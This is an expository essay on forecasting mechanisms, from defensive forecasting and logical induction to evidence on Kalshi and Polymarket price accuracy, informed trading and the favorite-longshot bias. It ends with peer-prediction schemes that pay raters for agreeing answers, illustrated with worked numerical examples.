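Glosten and Milgrom's dealer needs a starting probability and a model of its customers. *Defensive Forecasting* (Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, 2005) describes a game between a forecaster and a skeptic in which the forecaster needs neither. They trade tickets that pay $1 if an event happens. In each round, the skeptic first announces *S*(*p*), the number of tickets they would buy at each possible price *p*, with negative numbers meaning sales. The forecaster then announces a probability, which is also the price, and the skeptic gains *S*(*p*)(*y* − *p*), where *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A skeptic who gets rich has shown that the forecasts are bad. For example, if it rains on half of the days with a 30% forecast, anyone can profit by buying at 30 cents.

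The forecaster can always prevent this with a simple rule:

- If demand is zero at some price, announce that price.
- If the skeptic would buy at every price, announce 1.
- If the skeptic would sell at every price, announce 0.

In the first case there is no bet. In the second, the skeptic pays $1 each for tickets that pay at most $1, and in the third, the skeptic gives tickets away. The skeptic therefore can't gain in any round, even if an opponent picks the outcomes to make the forecaster look wrong. *Defensive forecasting for linear protocols* explains that the method is called defensive forecasting because the forecaster only tries to defend against the skeptic.

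The rule requires *S* to be continuous, so that demand can't go from positive to negative without passing through zero. Consider a skeptic who buys one ticket at any price below 50 cents and sells one at 50 cents or more. No price brings this demand to zero. If an opponent makes the event happen exactly when the forecast is below 50%, the forecaster loses at least 50 cents in every round. The statistician Philip Dawid used such a sequence in 1985 to show that no forecasting method is calibrated on every sequence. Vovk and colleagues answer that their forecasts would get closer and closer to 50%, and that an observer who could read only a limited number of decimal places couldn't detect the failure. Forecasters can also add randomness to their announcements. *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (2007) credits Foster and Vohra with that approach, and Kakade and Foster with noticing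 that very little randomness is sometimes enough.

To get useful forecasts, the forecaster needs a useful skeptic to defend against. Vovk and colleagues construct one who bets that past mistakes will continue:

*S*(*p*) = Σ *K*(*p*, *pᵢ*)(*yᵢ* − *pᵢ*).

The sum runs over all earlier rounds, and the weight *K* is 1 when the price equals the earlier forecast and falls toward zero as they move apart. Suppose the forecaster has said 30% ten times and the event happened five times, two more than expected. The forecaster has also said 70% ten times, and the event happened six times, one fewer than expected. With *K* = exp(−(*p* − *pᵢ*)²/0.04), demand is

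*S*(*p*) = 2 exp(−(*p* − 0.3)²/0.04) − exp(−(*p* − 0.7)²/0.04).

At 50 cents the skeptic would buy 0.37 tickets, and at 60 cents they would sell 0.57. The forecaster keeps halving the interval that contains the price where the skeptic's demand is zero, and arrives at 53.5%. At that price the first term of the demand is to buy half a ticket and the second is to sell half a ticket, so the forecaster has a balanced book. Unlike bets from loyal fans, this demand comes from a record of settled outcomes, so the forecast depends on what actually happened.

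This skeptic can't profit, so errors can't keep accumulating around any one price, and in the long run the forecasts are approximately calibrated. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) shows that for a closely related version the accumulated error grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds, so the error per round shrinks toward zero. Neither result assumes anything about how the outcomes arise. When Vovk and colleagues ran their method on 1,000 random bits followed by 1,000 zeros, its forecasts stayed near 50% at first, then fell fairly quickly.

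These guarantees hold only against the skeptics that the forecaster has considered. Perdomo and Recht start with an undemanding one, who checks only whether the average forecast matches the average outcome. The best defense is to repeat the last outcome, which keeps the two averages within 1/*T* of each other after *T* rounds. If the outcomes alternate between 1 and 0, starting with 1, a forecaster who starts with 0 and follows this rule is completely wrong in every round and still passes. That forecaster would fail the calibration test, but one who always said 50% would pass it. Only a skeptic who bets based on the previous outcome would force the forecaster to notice the alternation.

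Vovk and colleagues therefore let the skeptic use any information available before the round. Perdomo and Recht give a method for competing with a panel of experts. With a squared penalty, the forecaster's total penalty is at most (ln *N*)/2 above that of the best of *N* experts, or 2.3 for a panel of 100, however many rounds they play. *Defensive forecasting for optimal prediction with expert advice* (Vovk, 2007) showed that this kind of guarantee can hold even if the experts adjust their advice to the forecast itself. These guarantees don't help if the whole panel is bad. The forecaster has an advantage over any real dealer, because the skeptic reveals a complete demand schedule before the forecaster names a price.

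### Prices for mathematical claims

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) extends the idea to claims that people settle by proof or calculation. Anyone with enough time can work out whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, but someone who hasn't done so still needs a probability. Standard probability theory doesn't provide one, because it requires a logical consequence to be at least as probable as whatever implies it. Every true statement about the digits of π must therefore be at least as certain as 1 + 1 = 2.

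The market has a share for every sentence of a formal language, worth $1 if the sentence is true. A separate program slowly produces theorems. The traders are all the strategies that run in polynomial time, meaning that the time to compute each day's orders grows no faster than some fixed power of the day's number. A logical inductor is a sequence of daily prices that no such trader can exploit. A trader exploits the market if it makes unlimited profits over time while never risking more than a fixed amount.

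To find such prices, the algorithm simulates more and more traders, limits their budgets, and combines them into one large trader. It then searches for prices at which this combined trader could gain almost nothing that day. The trader's orders must vary continuously with the prices, for the same reason the skeptic's demand must. There are now many prices instead of one, so a fixed-point theorem replaces the search for a zero.

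The prices often reflect a pattern long before anyone can prove the individual cases. If a program's outputs always fall in a certain range, and the market kept underpricing claims that they do, a simple trader could buy those claims every day and profit as they were proved. If no efficient trader can predict the distant digits of π, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10% for those digits.

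Garrabrant and colleagues prove these results only for the long run. The prices become fully consistent with one another only in the limit, the known bounds on how fast they improve are poor, and they call the algorithm "ultimately impractical". The criterion allows any finite number of bad days. Someone could replace the first million days of prices with nonsense and still have a logical inductor, because a trader can make only a limited profit from a million days. So even if we know that a set of prices meets the criterion, we can't tell how accurate today's price is.

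Some sentences can't be proved or disproved. If shares paid out only on proof, the market would be forecasting provability, and an undecidable claim and its negation would both be worthless. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) describes how logical induction avoids this. It values traders' holdings in every "world", meaning every assignment of true and false that basic logic and the theorems proved so far allow. A share in a claim plus a share in its negation is worth $1 in every world, even if neither is ever proved. If the pair kept selling for 90 cents, a trader could exploit the market by buying it repeatedly, so the two prices must approach a total of $1. This keeps the prices consistent with each other, but because neither share is ever settled, no payout moves either price toward the truth.

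### When informed traders are missing, unpaid or too numerous

A real dealer can't simulate its customers, so it depends on informed people trading with it. If none do, and the dealer knows it, the bid and ask coincide and the price stays at the dealer's first guess. If the dealer wrongly assumes that 20% of its customers are informed, the price moves in response to trades that carry no information. In 100 trades decided by coin tosses, a surplus of ten purchases or ten sales is common, and it would move the price from 50% to 98% or 2%, respectively. The dealer might not notice its mistake, because it would still earn its spread.

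Informed traders also need to earn enough to cover their research. The economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz argued in 1980 that prices can't fully reflect information that is costly to gather, because nobody could then recover the cost of gathering it. Suppose the price is *π* and the dealer charges no spread. Someone who learns the answer buys if it is yes and sells if it is no, for an average gain of 2*π*(1 − *π*), which is 50 cents at a price of 50% and 9.5 cents at 95%. If learning the answer costs 10 cents per contract traded, research stops paying just before the price reaches 95%. The price can then stay there even if the event isn't going to happen.

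A market can also have too many informed traders. Suppose an event has a 20% chance of happening and 30% of arriving traders know whether it will. Half of the liquidity traders would buy at 20 cents, a quarter at 30 cents, and none at 40. At an ask of 30 cents, the dealer earns about $1.75 from liquidity traders and loses $4.20 to informed ones for every 100 arrivals. No other ask covers the losses either, so the dealer stops selling. Glosten and Milgrom point out that such a shutdown tends to persist. Trades had carried the information into the price, so dealers can't safely return until the informed traders leave or their information gets out some other way.

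### Dealers on Kalshi

Bartlett and O'Hara (2026), in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, looked for informed trading in 41.6 million trades on Kalshi, an American exchange for contracts that pay $1 if an event happens. Any person or firm can act as a dealer there by posting standing offers. Those who post offers are called makers, and those who accept them are called takers. Kalshi publishes which side each taker bought and how each contract settled, so Bartlett and O'Hara could calculate whether the maker or the taker profited from each trade.

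They compared contracts about a single company or person with contracts about broad quantities such as a stock index. A few insiders can know in advance whether a celebrity will attend an event, but hardly anyone can know where an index will end up. Kyle's lambda, a measure of price impact, was significantly higher for the single-name contracts, even after adjusting for trading volume and price level. Almost all of the price impact was permanent, and the temporary part that inventory management would produce was statistically significant in only 7% of markets.

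The direction of trading also predicted outcomes in single-name markets. Bartlett and O'Hara looked at moments when recent orders had been most one-sided and the price was between 30 and 70 cents. In single-name markets, the event happened 35.9% of the time if the orders had favored yes and 22.0% if they had favored no. In broad markets, the figures were 50.0% and 50.2%.

So single-name trades carry information, as Glosten and Milgrom assume, but the makers' profits don't fit their model. In the worked example, with a price of 50 cents and 20% informed traders, a maker needs to charge 10 cents above the middle price to break even. Kalshi makers charged about 3 cents on average, which would cover their losses only if no more than 6% of traders were informed. Yet they earned 1.91 cents per contract in single-name markets, more than twice the 0.82 cents they earned in broad ones. These figures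 exclude trading fees and assume that makers hold their contracts until settlement.

The money came from takers who habitually overpaid for yes. In single-name markets, yes contracts at every price level cost more on average than they paid back. Those priced in the forties paid out only 37% of the time. The table shows the makers' profits in these markets, in millions of dollars.

| | Event didn't happen | Event happened |
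|---|---|---|
| From takers who bought yes | +18.22 | −8.31 |
| From takers who bought no | −11.97 | +6.65 |

The makers' total gain was $4.58 million. The negative entries include losses to traders who guessed correctly as well as to informed traders, so the price movements and the one-sided orders are better evidence that some takers knew more than the makers did.

Two markets from early 2026 show that makers can either profit or lose when some takers are better informed. Takers traded 888,006 contracts on whether Jeff Bezos would attend the Super Bowl, and some of the takers reportedly belonged to a student fraternity that had heard about the family's plans. The price of yes fell from about 70 to 30 cents, and Bezos did not attend. The makers still made $29,274 because so many other people had bought yes. In the other market, takers bet on whether Netflix would say "Warner Bros" during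 an earnings interview. An executive said "Warner Brothers", which didn't count under the rules. Takers who realized this bought large amounts of no, and the makers lost $75,754 over the life of the market.

In Glosten and Milgrom's model, such steady profits would attract rivals, who would undercut one another until yes was no longer overpriced. Bartlett and O'Hara argue that the overpricing persists because the trade is too risky to do on a large scale. A maker who had only ever sold yes would have earned $9.91 million, more than twice what the makers earned by trading both sides. But the results would have varied more than three times as much from market to market, and in the fifth of markets where this strategy did worst, the event always happened. The maker usually has nothing to hedge with, and by the time it tries to get out after informed traders arrive, the price has already moved.

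Makers can therefore stay in business without correcting the price, as long as they earn more from people who overpay than they lose to informed traders. Competition hasn't removed the bias so far. In single-name markets, takers ended up on the losing side more often relative to chance as trading grew from early 2025, while makers' profit stayed between about one and three cents per contract.

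## Prediction markets where traders only want profit

People who trade on a prediction market want to make money, and none of them needs to care whether the price is a good forecast. They trade contracts that pay $1 if some event happens and nothing otherwise. News reports often quote the prices as probabilities. Lux and Sapozhnikov (2026) report in *The Wisdom of the Crowds* that traders exchanged nearly $64 billion in 2025 and were on pace for $325 billion in 2026.

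Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026), in *Makers and Takers*, show how a price formed in one Kalshi market in May 2025. The contract paid $1 if US consumer prices had risen by more than 0.3% in April. A taker could buy yes for 32 cents or no for 72 cents. Because one yes and one no together always pay $1, the offer of no at 72 cents came from a maker trying to buy yes for 28 cents. Someone who put the chance at 35% could pay 32 cents immediately, or bid 30 cents and hope a taker accepted. Only $33.60 worth of yes was on offer at 32 cents, so a $100 order would have used it up and continued at 33 cents. Kalshi's website displayed 28%, the price of the last trade.

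### What the price means

Manski (2004), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, asked what a prediction market's price reveals about the traders' beliefs. If every trader has a fixed budget and spends all of it on whichever side looks underpriced, supply equals demand when the share of the money bet on yes equals the price of yes. This is also the condition for a balanced book. At a price of 60 cents, 60% of the money belongs to traders who put the chance above 60%, and 40% to traders who put it lower.

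That allows a wide range of average beliefs. If the first group is certain the event will happen and the second puts its chance at just under 60%, the average is almost 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 84%. If the first group puts the chance at just over 60% and the second is certain the event won't happen, the average is barely above 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0 = 36%. In general, a price *p* is compatible with any average belief between *p*² and 2*p* − *p*². This range is widest at 50 cents, where it runs from 25% to 75%. At 95 cents, it runs only from about 90% to just under 100%.

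Manski's traders bet everything they have on the slightest disagreement with the price. Gjerstad (2004), in *Risk Aversion, Beliefs, and Prediction Market Equilibrium*, and Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, considered more cautious ones with logarithmic utility, which means that a 10% gain in wealth is worth the same to a rich trader as to a poor one. A trader with wealth *w* and belief *q* then buys

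*w*(*q* − *p*) / (*p*(1 − *p*))

contracts, where a negative number means buying no. Demand is proportional to the gap between belief and price, so purchases and sales cancel exactly when the price equals the average belief. This holds for any distribution of beliefs, as long as richer traders don't hold systematically different ones. In the bookmaker example with estimates spread evenly from 50% to 70%, equal stakes produced a balanced price of 58.3%. Traders with logarithmic utility would produce 60%.

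With other attitudes to risk, the price usually stays close to the average. Wolfers and Zitzewitz calculated that if beliefs are spread over ten percentage points, the price typically differs from the average by less than one point. But He and Treich (2017), in *Prediction Market Bias under Risk Aversion and Heterogeneous Beliefs*, proved that only logarithmic utility makes the price equal the average for every distribution of beliefs. Other utility functions do so in special cases. For example, if beliefs are symmetric around 50% and only one price balances supply and demand, that price will be 50 cents whatever utility function the traders share.

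Even with logarithmic utility, the market price can differ from traders' beliefs if the event also affects their wealth outside the market. Suppose everyone has $100, puts the chance at 60%, and will receive another $50 if the event happens. A contract that pays $1 if the event happens is worth less to them because they will already be richer in that case. He and Treich's formula gives a price of 60/(100 + 50 × 0.4) = 50 cents, which implies a probability ten points below what everyone believes.

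All these theorems compare the price with traders' beliefs, not with the truth. Marginal Revolution's *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004) replied to Manski that supporters of prediction markets had claimed only that the price predicted well, not that it was the average belief. This is fair, but it doesn't explain why the price should predict well. If traders are right on average, a price near their average belief is accurate. Otherwise, something has to give the better forecasters more influence on the price.

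### How money moves to better forecasters

Good forecasters win money from bad ones and can then place larger bets. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, worked out how this affects the price if all traders follow the Kelly criterion, a rule for betting the share of one's wealth that maximizes long-run growth. A trader whose belief *q* is above the price *p* bets the share (*q* − *p*)/(1 − *p*) on yes, and one whose belief is below the price bets (*p* − *q*)/*p* on no. Traders with logarithmic utility would make the same bets, so the price is again an average of traders' beliefs, weighted by their wealth.

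Suppose Ann and Ben have $50 each and bet on a series of similar events. Ann always puts the chance at 80% and Ben at 40%, so the first price is 60 cents. Ann spends half her money, $25, on 41.7 yes contracts. Ben spends a third of his, $16.67, on 41.7 no contracts. The event happens, which leaves Ann with $66.67 and Ben with $33.33.

Ann now has two thirds of the money, so the second price is 2/3 × 80 + 1/3 × 40 = 66.7 cents. If the event happens again, Ann will have $80 and Ben $20, and the next price will be 72 cents. If it doesn't, Ann will have $40 and Ben $60, and the next price will be 56 cents. The price changes with the results even though neither of them changes their mind.

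It has changed exactly as Bayes' theorem requires. Suppose an observer starts out thinking that Ann's and Ben's forecasts are equally likely to be the right ones. After the first event, the observer should give Ann's forecast a probability of (0.5 × 0.8)/0.6 = 2/3, which is Ann's share of the money.

Beygelzimer and colleagues also show how far the market can fall behind its best trader. They give each forecast a penalty of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability it gave to what actually happened. The market price's total penalty exceeds any trader's by at most ln(1/*w*), where *w* is that trader's initial share of the wealth, regardless of the number of events or their outcomes. If the best forecaster starts as one of 100 equally rich traders, the price's total penalty can exceed that trader's by at most about 4.6.

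This guarantee, like the defensive forecaster's guarantee about a panel of experts, is of little use if all the traders forecast badly. If every trader puts the chance of an event between 70% and 90%, the price will stay in that range even if the event never happens.

Real traders also don't follow the Kelly criterion closely. The median trade on Kalshi in Bürgi and colleagues' data was $35, and they think such stakes are very unlikely to follow it. Cautious gamblers often bet a fixed fraction of the Kelly amount, which is equivalent to betting the full amount with a belief somewhere between their own and the market price. In a simulation with 100 traders who bet a fifth of the Kelly amount on an event with a 50% chance, the price depended too much on recent results and was still fluctuating after 150 rounds. With full Kelly bets, the price followed the observed frequency of the event almost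 exactly. Winners can also withdraw their money, and losers can deposit more.

### How accurate the prices are

Bürgi and colleagues collected prices for 46,282 Kalshi contracts from 2021 to April 2025, each with at least $1,000 of trading. They recorded the last price before closing and, where they could, the price at the same time on each of the ten days before. Events with higher prices happened more often, and the average absolute gap between price and outcome shrank every day, and shrank most on the last day.

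Absolute error is not a proper score, so it can fall just because prices become more extreme. But Kalshi's prices were about as well calibrated at closing as they had been ten days earlier, so most of the drop in error probably came from new information.

The prices also had a clear favorite-longshot bias. Buyers of contracts that cost less than 10 cents lost over 60% of their money on average, including fees, while contracts above 50 cents earned a small profit. These losses make the forecasts look worse than they were. Bürgi and colleagues point out that someone who pays 5 cents for contracts that win 3% of the time loses 40%, although the price is only two percentage points too high. The trader on the other side pays 95 cents to bet on "no" and gains about 2%. The bias was not much weaker in the most heavily traded fifth of contracts, so more trading alone does not seem to remove it.

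On Polymarket, Kalshi's largest competitor, the size of the bias depends on how one averages returns. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) studied 588 million trades by 2.48 million accounts. Purchases below 10 cents lost 19.3% of the money spent, although the estimate is uncertain enough to be compatible with no loss. They lost 6.3% if every contract counted equally. But Polymarket groups related contracts, such as one for each candidate in an election, and if every group counted equally, the same purchases gained 4.1%. Groups with many contracts tended to have worse returns on longshots. In sports, longshots made a profit whether the average was weighted by money spent or counted every contract equally.

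Calibration varies by subject too. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, used 353 million trades on both exchanges and fitted the equation

log odds of the event = *a* + *b* × log odds implied by the price.

If *a* is zero and *b* is 1, the prices are calibrated. If *b* is larger, they are too close to 50%, and if it is smaller, they are too extreme. For political contracts on Kalshi between two days and a week before closing, *b* was 1.83. A price of 70 cents implies log odds of 0.85, and 1.83 × 0.85 = 1.55, or a probability of 83%. The table applies the same calculation to other values of *b* that Le estimated for Kalshi, setting *a* to zero.

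| Chance implied by a 70-cent price | Last hour | 12–24 hours before closing | 2–7 days before | Over a month before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 76% | 78% | 83% | 81% |
| Sports | 72% | 71% | 71% | 81% |
| Weather | 64% | 68% | 73% | 76% |

Political prices on Polymarket were also too close to 50%. But many political contracts depend on the same few elections, and Le estimates that roughly half of the variation in *b* across subjects, times and trade sizes is noise.

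Qiu and Qiu (2026), in *Time-Varying Favorite—Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets*, found similar overconfidence in 2,189 markets on the daily high temperature in ten cities. Six hours before the day's peak, temperature ranges priced between 75 and 95 cents won about ten percentage points less often than their prices implied. Three proper scores still improved as the peak approached, because most of the other prices were close to calibrated. A trader who had bet against these favorites in July 2026 would have made about 51% after fees. However, that estimate is based on only 184 bets, has a margin of error from about 2% to 103%, and ignores the difficulty of trading at the average price.

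Elections attract the most attention, but they offer few independent tests. Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, compared forecasts of the 2024 US presidential election over its last month by their average squared error, where lower is better and a constant forecast of 50% would score 0.25. Kalshi, Polymarket, the Betfair exchange and British bookmakers scored between 0.166 and 0.185, and three models based on polls scored between 0.241 and 0.252. But a constant forecast of 59% for Donald Trump would have scored 0.168, so the comparison mostly shows which forecasters leaned toward the eventual winner. Kalshi also did better than the models in each of the seven battleground states, but Trump won all of them, so those results may reflect the same lean.

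Nineteen Senate races add somewhat more evidence in Kalshi's favor. But in 24 House races, Kalshi did worse than FiveThirtyEight's polling model, scoring 0.241 to the model's 0.192, where lower is better. Traders had put less than $250,000 into those House markets in total, so nobody stood to earn much by correcting the prices.

### The crowd or an informed minority

Roberto Gómez-Cram, a finance professor at London Business School, and colleagues tested the usual explanation for the accuracy of prediction markets, the wisdom of crowds, in which many independent errors cancel. They studied 1.7 million Polymarket accounts that traded $13.7 billion between 2023 and 2025. Gómez-Cram explains in *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?* that about 3% of accounts made profits persistently, and that these accounts drove most of the movement in prices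 toward the outcomes. The majority did most of the trading but didn't make prices more accurate, and their losses went to the minority as profit.

The same article reports that prediction markets correctly forecast 78% of companies' earnings results one day ahead, compared with 62% for Wall Street analysts. Traders bet on whether earnings would exceed the analysts' own consensus. Analysts may be easy to beat, because they revise their forecasts infrequently and have conflicts of interest (Gómez-Cram, Guo and colleagues, *Financial Prediction Markets*, 2025).

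Crane and Strumpf's data show how a small group can outweigh a biased crowd. Kalshi's election traders in 2024 were 86% male, and half were under 30. The money came from areas where only 28% of the vote was Republican, yet 60% of it went to Republican positions. People who traded only once put 73% of their money on Kamala Harris. Those who made more than 100 trades accounted for 93% of the money, and which side they took was unrelated to how their neighborhood voted.

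PredictIt, an older exchange, allowed each trader to invest only $850 in a contract. In its 2016 presidential market, registered Democrats put 36% of their shares on Trump and registered Republicans 58%. Crane and Strumpf argue that the limit prevented traders who only wanted profit from outweighing partisans. Kalshi and PredictIt differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the limit.

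Large sums don't always come from people who know more. The top 1% of profitable Polymarket users take 76.5% of the profits, according to *Whether Is Not When* (2026). We would expect such concentration under the Kelly model, but luck alone could also produce some of it. Le found that in Kalshi's political markets, prices were further from calibrated in trades of more than 100 contracts (*b* = 1.74) than in single-contract trades (*b* = 1.19). This gap was less certain on Polymarket. *Prediction Laundering* (2026) criticizes the idea that Polymarket prices express a collective belief, since a few traders with a lot of capital can dominate them, though this matters to someone who wants a forecast only if those traders are wrong.

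If a skilled minority makes markets accurate, a market may be only one way to find those people. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2024) found markets and polls of forecasters equally good at identifying the best people, and recommends choosing a small group of them to make the forecasts. Real money may not be essential either. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) cites evidence that sports forecasts were about equally accurate whether traders staked play money or their own cash, but that cash stakes improved forecasts of other kinds of events.

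### Keynes's beauty contest and the role of settlement

A trader who wants only profit can ignore the event if someone else will pay more for the contract than they did. In *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936), John Maynard Keynes compared professional investment to a newspaper competition. Readers pick the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs, and the prize goes to whoever comes closest to the average choice of all the competitors. A sensible competitor ignores their own taste and guesses what the others will choose, who are doing the same.

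Suppose all traders know an event has a 30% chance, but each expects the others to say 60%. If they earn money by matching the average answer, everyone should say 60%, and nobody has a reason to change. The same would be true of any other number they all expected. Now suppose settlement makes the best answer depend 10% on the actual chance and 90% on what others say. Someone who expects the others to say 60% should answer 0.1 × 30 + 0.9 × 60 = 57%. If everyone expects 57%, the best answer becomes 54.3%, then 51.9%, and so on toward 30%, the only answer nobody has a reason to change.

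So in principle, even a small link to the facts is enough to make the answers accurate. In practice, people may stop reasoning after a step or two, which would leave their answers above 50%. They also need to know the chance, or at least have useful evidence about it.

A prediction market ties profit to the truth because each contract eventually pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If the event has a 30% chance, someone who buys at 60 cents can still hope to resell at 65, but whoever owns the contract at the end collects only 30 cents on average. As the end approaches, fewer buyers can expect to resell. If nobody will ever settle the question, the contract never pays out, and the price could stay at 60 cents indefinitely.

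Settlement does less to keep prices accurate when it is far off. Averaged over subjects and trade sizes on Kalshi, Le's *b* rises from 0.99 in the last hour to 1.32 more than a month before closing, which means that the earlier prices are too close to 50%. This may be partly because a trade ties up money until settlement. Suppose an event has a 1% chance of happening within a year and a yes contract costs 4 cents. Someone who buys a no contract for 96 cents gets back 99 cents on average, a return of about 3%. If a savings account pays as much, traders have no reason to correct the price. Bürgi and colleagues credit this explanation to Page and Clemen's research on contracts far from closing.

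### Manipulation and disputed results

A trader may also want to move the price, for example to make a candidate look popular, but is likely to lose money when the contracts settle. To keep the price of a contract worth 40 cents at 60 cents, a manipulator has to buy from everyone willing to sell at that price, losing an average of 20 cents per contract. *Crowds Believe in You* cites evidence that attempted manipulation can even improve accuracy, because the easy profits attract informed traders. But it adds that this correction depends on such traders being available and willing to trade. The paper itself studies an error that persists in online markets, where traders overestimate how often people will achieve their own goals.

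Manipulation is hard to distinguish from a confident bet by price alone. In the fall of 2024, when Polymarket favored Trump by more than the polls did, the economist Rajiv Sethi suggested manipulation as the likely cause. According to Crane and Strumpf, he withdrew the suggestion two weeks later, once the suspected trader's identity and motive were known.

Some traders fake activity instead of trying to move the price. In wash trading, people trade with themselves or with partners, which raises volume without anyone taking on real risk. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe looked for it on Polymarket by flagging accounts that traded mostly with a few others. These were 17.7% of accounts but made only 3.9% of purchases by value. Honest traders who have traded only once or twice can also fit this pattern, so the share of accounts flagged is a poor measure of how common wash trading is.

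A market can settle differently from what people thought they were betting on. In Kalshi's Netflix market, where "Warner Brothers" did not count as "Warner Bros", the traders who profited had forecast how Kalshi would apply its wording. If voters decided disputed cases and were rewarded for siding with the majority, traders would have to forecast the vote, and voters would have to guess one another's answers, as in Keynes's competition.

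## Raters rewarded for agreeing with one another

A majority can be far more reliable than any of its members. Suppose people vote on a question of fact, each is right 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority of three voters is right 64.8% of the time, and the majority of 101 about 98%. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, the majority of 101 is right about 2% of the time. The jury theorem, which the French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet published in 1785, says that as the number of independent voters grows, the majority's accuracy approaches 100% if each voter is more often right than wrong, and zero if each is more often wrong than right.

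Even a weak correlation between voters can ruin this. Suppose each voter has a 30% chance of repeating what a newspaper says and otherwise judges alone. The newspaper is also right 60% of the time, so each voter is still right 60% of the time. When the newspaper is right, each voter is right with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 72%, and the majority of 101 voters is almost always right. When the newspaper is wrong, each voter is right with probability 0.7 × 0.6 = 42%, and the majority is right only about 5% of the time. Overall, the majority is right 62% of the time, hardly better than one voter, although the correlation between any two votes is just 0.09. Adding voters would make the majority slightly less accurate, because it would match the newspaper even more often. A large crowd can correct the newspaper's mistakes only if each voter repeats it less than one time in six.

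### Paying for matching answers

Condorcet's voters say what they think, but people who answer questions for money may guess, because finding out takes effort. A proper scoring rule gives them a reason to be careful if somebody will learn the truth later. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2025) points out that this holds even if each answer has only a small chance of being checked. If nobody will ever check the answers, whoever pays for them can only compare them with one another.

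The simplest scheme is output agreement, which rewards people for giving the same answer. Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish turned it into a computer game in 2004. Two players saw the same image and scored if they typed the same label. To prevent collusion, the game banned some words and matched players at random for each image.

Output agreement rewards honesty if raters' beliefs are self-dominating. *Peer Truth Serum* (Faltings, Jurca and Radanovic, 2017) defines beliefs as self-dominating when each rater thinks another rater most probably saw the same thing they did. Two people who count the customers in the same restaurant at the same moment would normally satisfy this condition. But Lehmann describes a player who recognizes an animal as an Iberian lynx and doubts that the other player will. That player is more likely to match the other by typing "lynx".

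The condition can also fail for observations that matter more. Suppose buyers of a new kettle report whether it leaks, and each earns $1 for matching another buyer's report. At first, everyone expects 10% of kettles to leak. A buyer whose kettle leaks suspects a design fault and now thinks another buyer's kettle has a 30% chance of leaking. If the others are honest, reporting the leak earns 30 cents on average and reporting no leak earns 70 cents. If everyone reasons this way, nobody reports a leak, no matter how many kettles leak.

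### Paying more for uncommon answers

Faltings and colleagues' peer truth serum corrects for common answers by paying more for a match on a rare one. If an answer makes up a share *R* of the published reports so far, a match on it pays 1/*R* dollars. The table shows what a buyer can expect to earn if the others are honest. A buyer whose kettle doesn't leak thinks another kettle has a 7.8% chance of leaking, which is consistent with the 10% everyone started from.

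| Payment scheme | Saw a leak, reports it | Saw a leak, hides it | Saw no leak, says so | Saw no leak, reports one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 for any match | $0.30 | $0.70 | $0.92 | $0.08 |
| Peer truth serum, 10% of published reports are leaks | $3.00 | $0.78 | $1.02 | $0.78 |
| Peer truth serum, 50% of published reports are leaks | $0.60 | $1.40 | $1.84 | $0.16 |

With a published share of 10%, both kinds of buyer expect to earn the most by reporting honestly. A buyer who saw a leak does best to report it, even though most kettles are sound, because seeing it tripled the buyer's estimate for leaks and lowered the estimate for sound kettles. Faltings and colleagues call beliefs self-predicting if the observed answer always has the largest proportional increase in probability. Someone who hasn't opened the box expects $1 from either report, so the organizer can subtract $1 from every payment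 to ensure that guessers earn nothing on average.

The last row shows what happens if the published share starts far too high. Buyers then hide their leaks, but each false report lowers the share, and once it falls below 30%, reporting a leak earns a larger reward than hiding it. Faltings and colleagues call such false reports helpful because they move the published share toward the true rate. This happens only if the buyers' shared expectation is on the same side of the published share as the true rate.

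The Bayesian truth serum, which Dražen Prelec proposed in 2004, doesn't need any earlier reports. People give their own answer and also predict what share of the others will give each answer. An answer then earns

log(actual share / average predicted share),

where the average is geometric, and people earn a separate reward for accurate predictions. Suppose 20% of buyers report a leak. They predicted that 30% would, and the other buyers predicted 7.8%, so the average prediction is 10.2%. Leaks turned out to be surprisingly common, and reporting one earns log(20/10.2) = 0.67. Reporting a sound kettle loses 0.09. If only 5% had reported leaks, those buyers would have lost instead. But someone with a leaking kettle has reason to think that leaks are more common than people with sound kettles will predict, so honesty has the higher expected score.

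### Empty answers and incompatible beliefs

Raters can also match one another without looking at anything. If all buyers say their kettle is fine, output agreement pays each of them $1, compared with an average of 86 cents if they are honest. Under the peer truth serum, they would do better to agree on the rare answer. While leaks make up 10% of the published reports, each buyer would earn $10 if they all reported a leak, compared with an average of $1.22 if they were honest. The payment would fall toward $1 as false reports accumulated, but no buyer could gain by being the only honest one, because an honest report of a sound kettle would match nobody else's. Faltings and colleagues assume that raters don't collude.

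Prelec's scheme makes empty agreement less attractive. If everyone gives the same answer and predicts that everyone will, the answer is exactly as common as predicted and scores log(1) = 0. Prelec proved that in a large population no equilibrium gives higher scores than honesty. Some give equal scores, though. For example, if all buyers swapped the words "leak" and "no leak", their scores wouldn't change.

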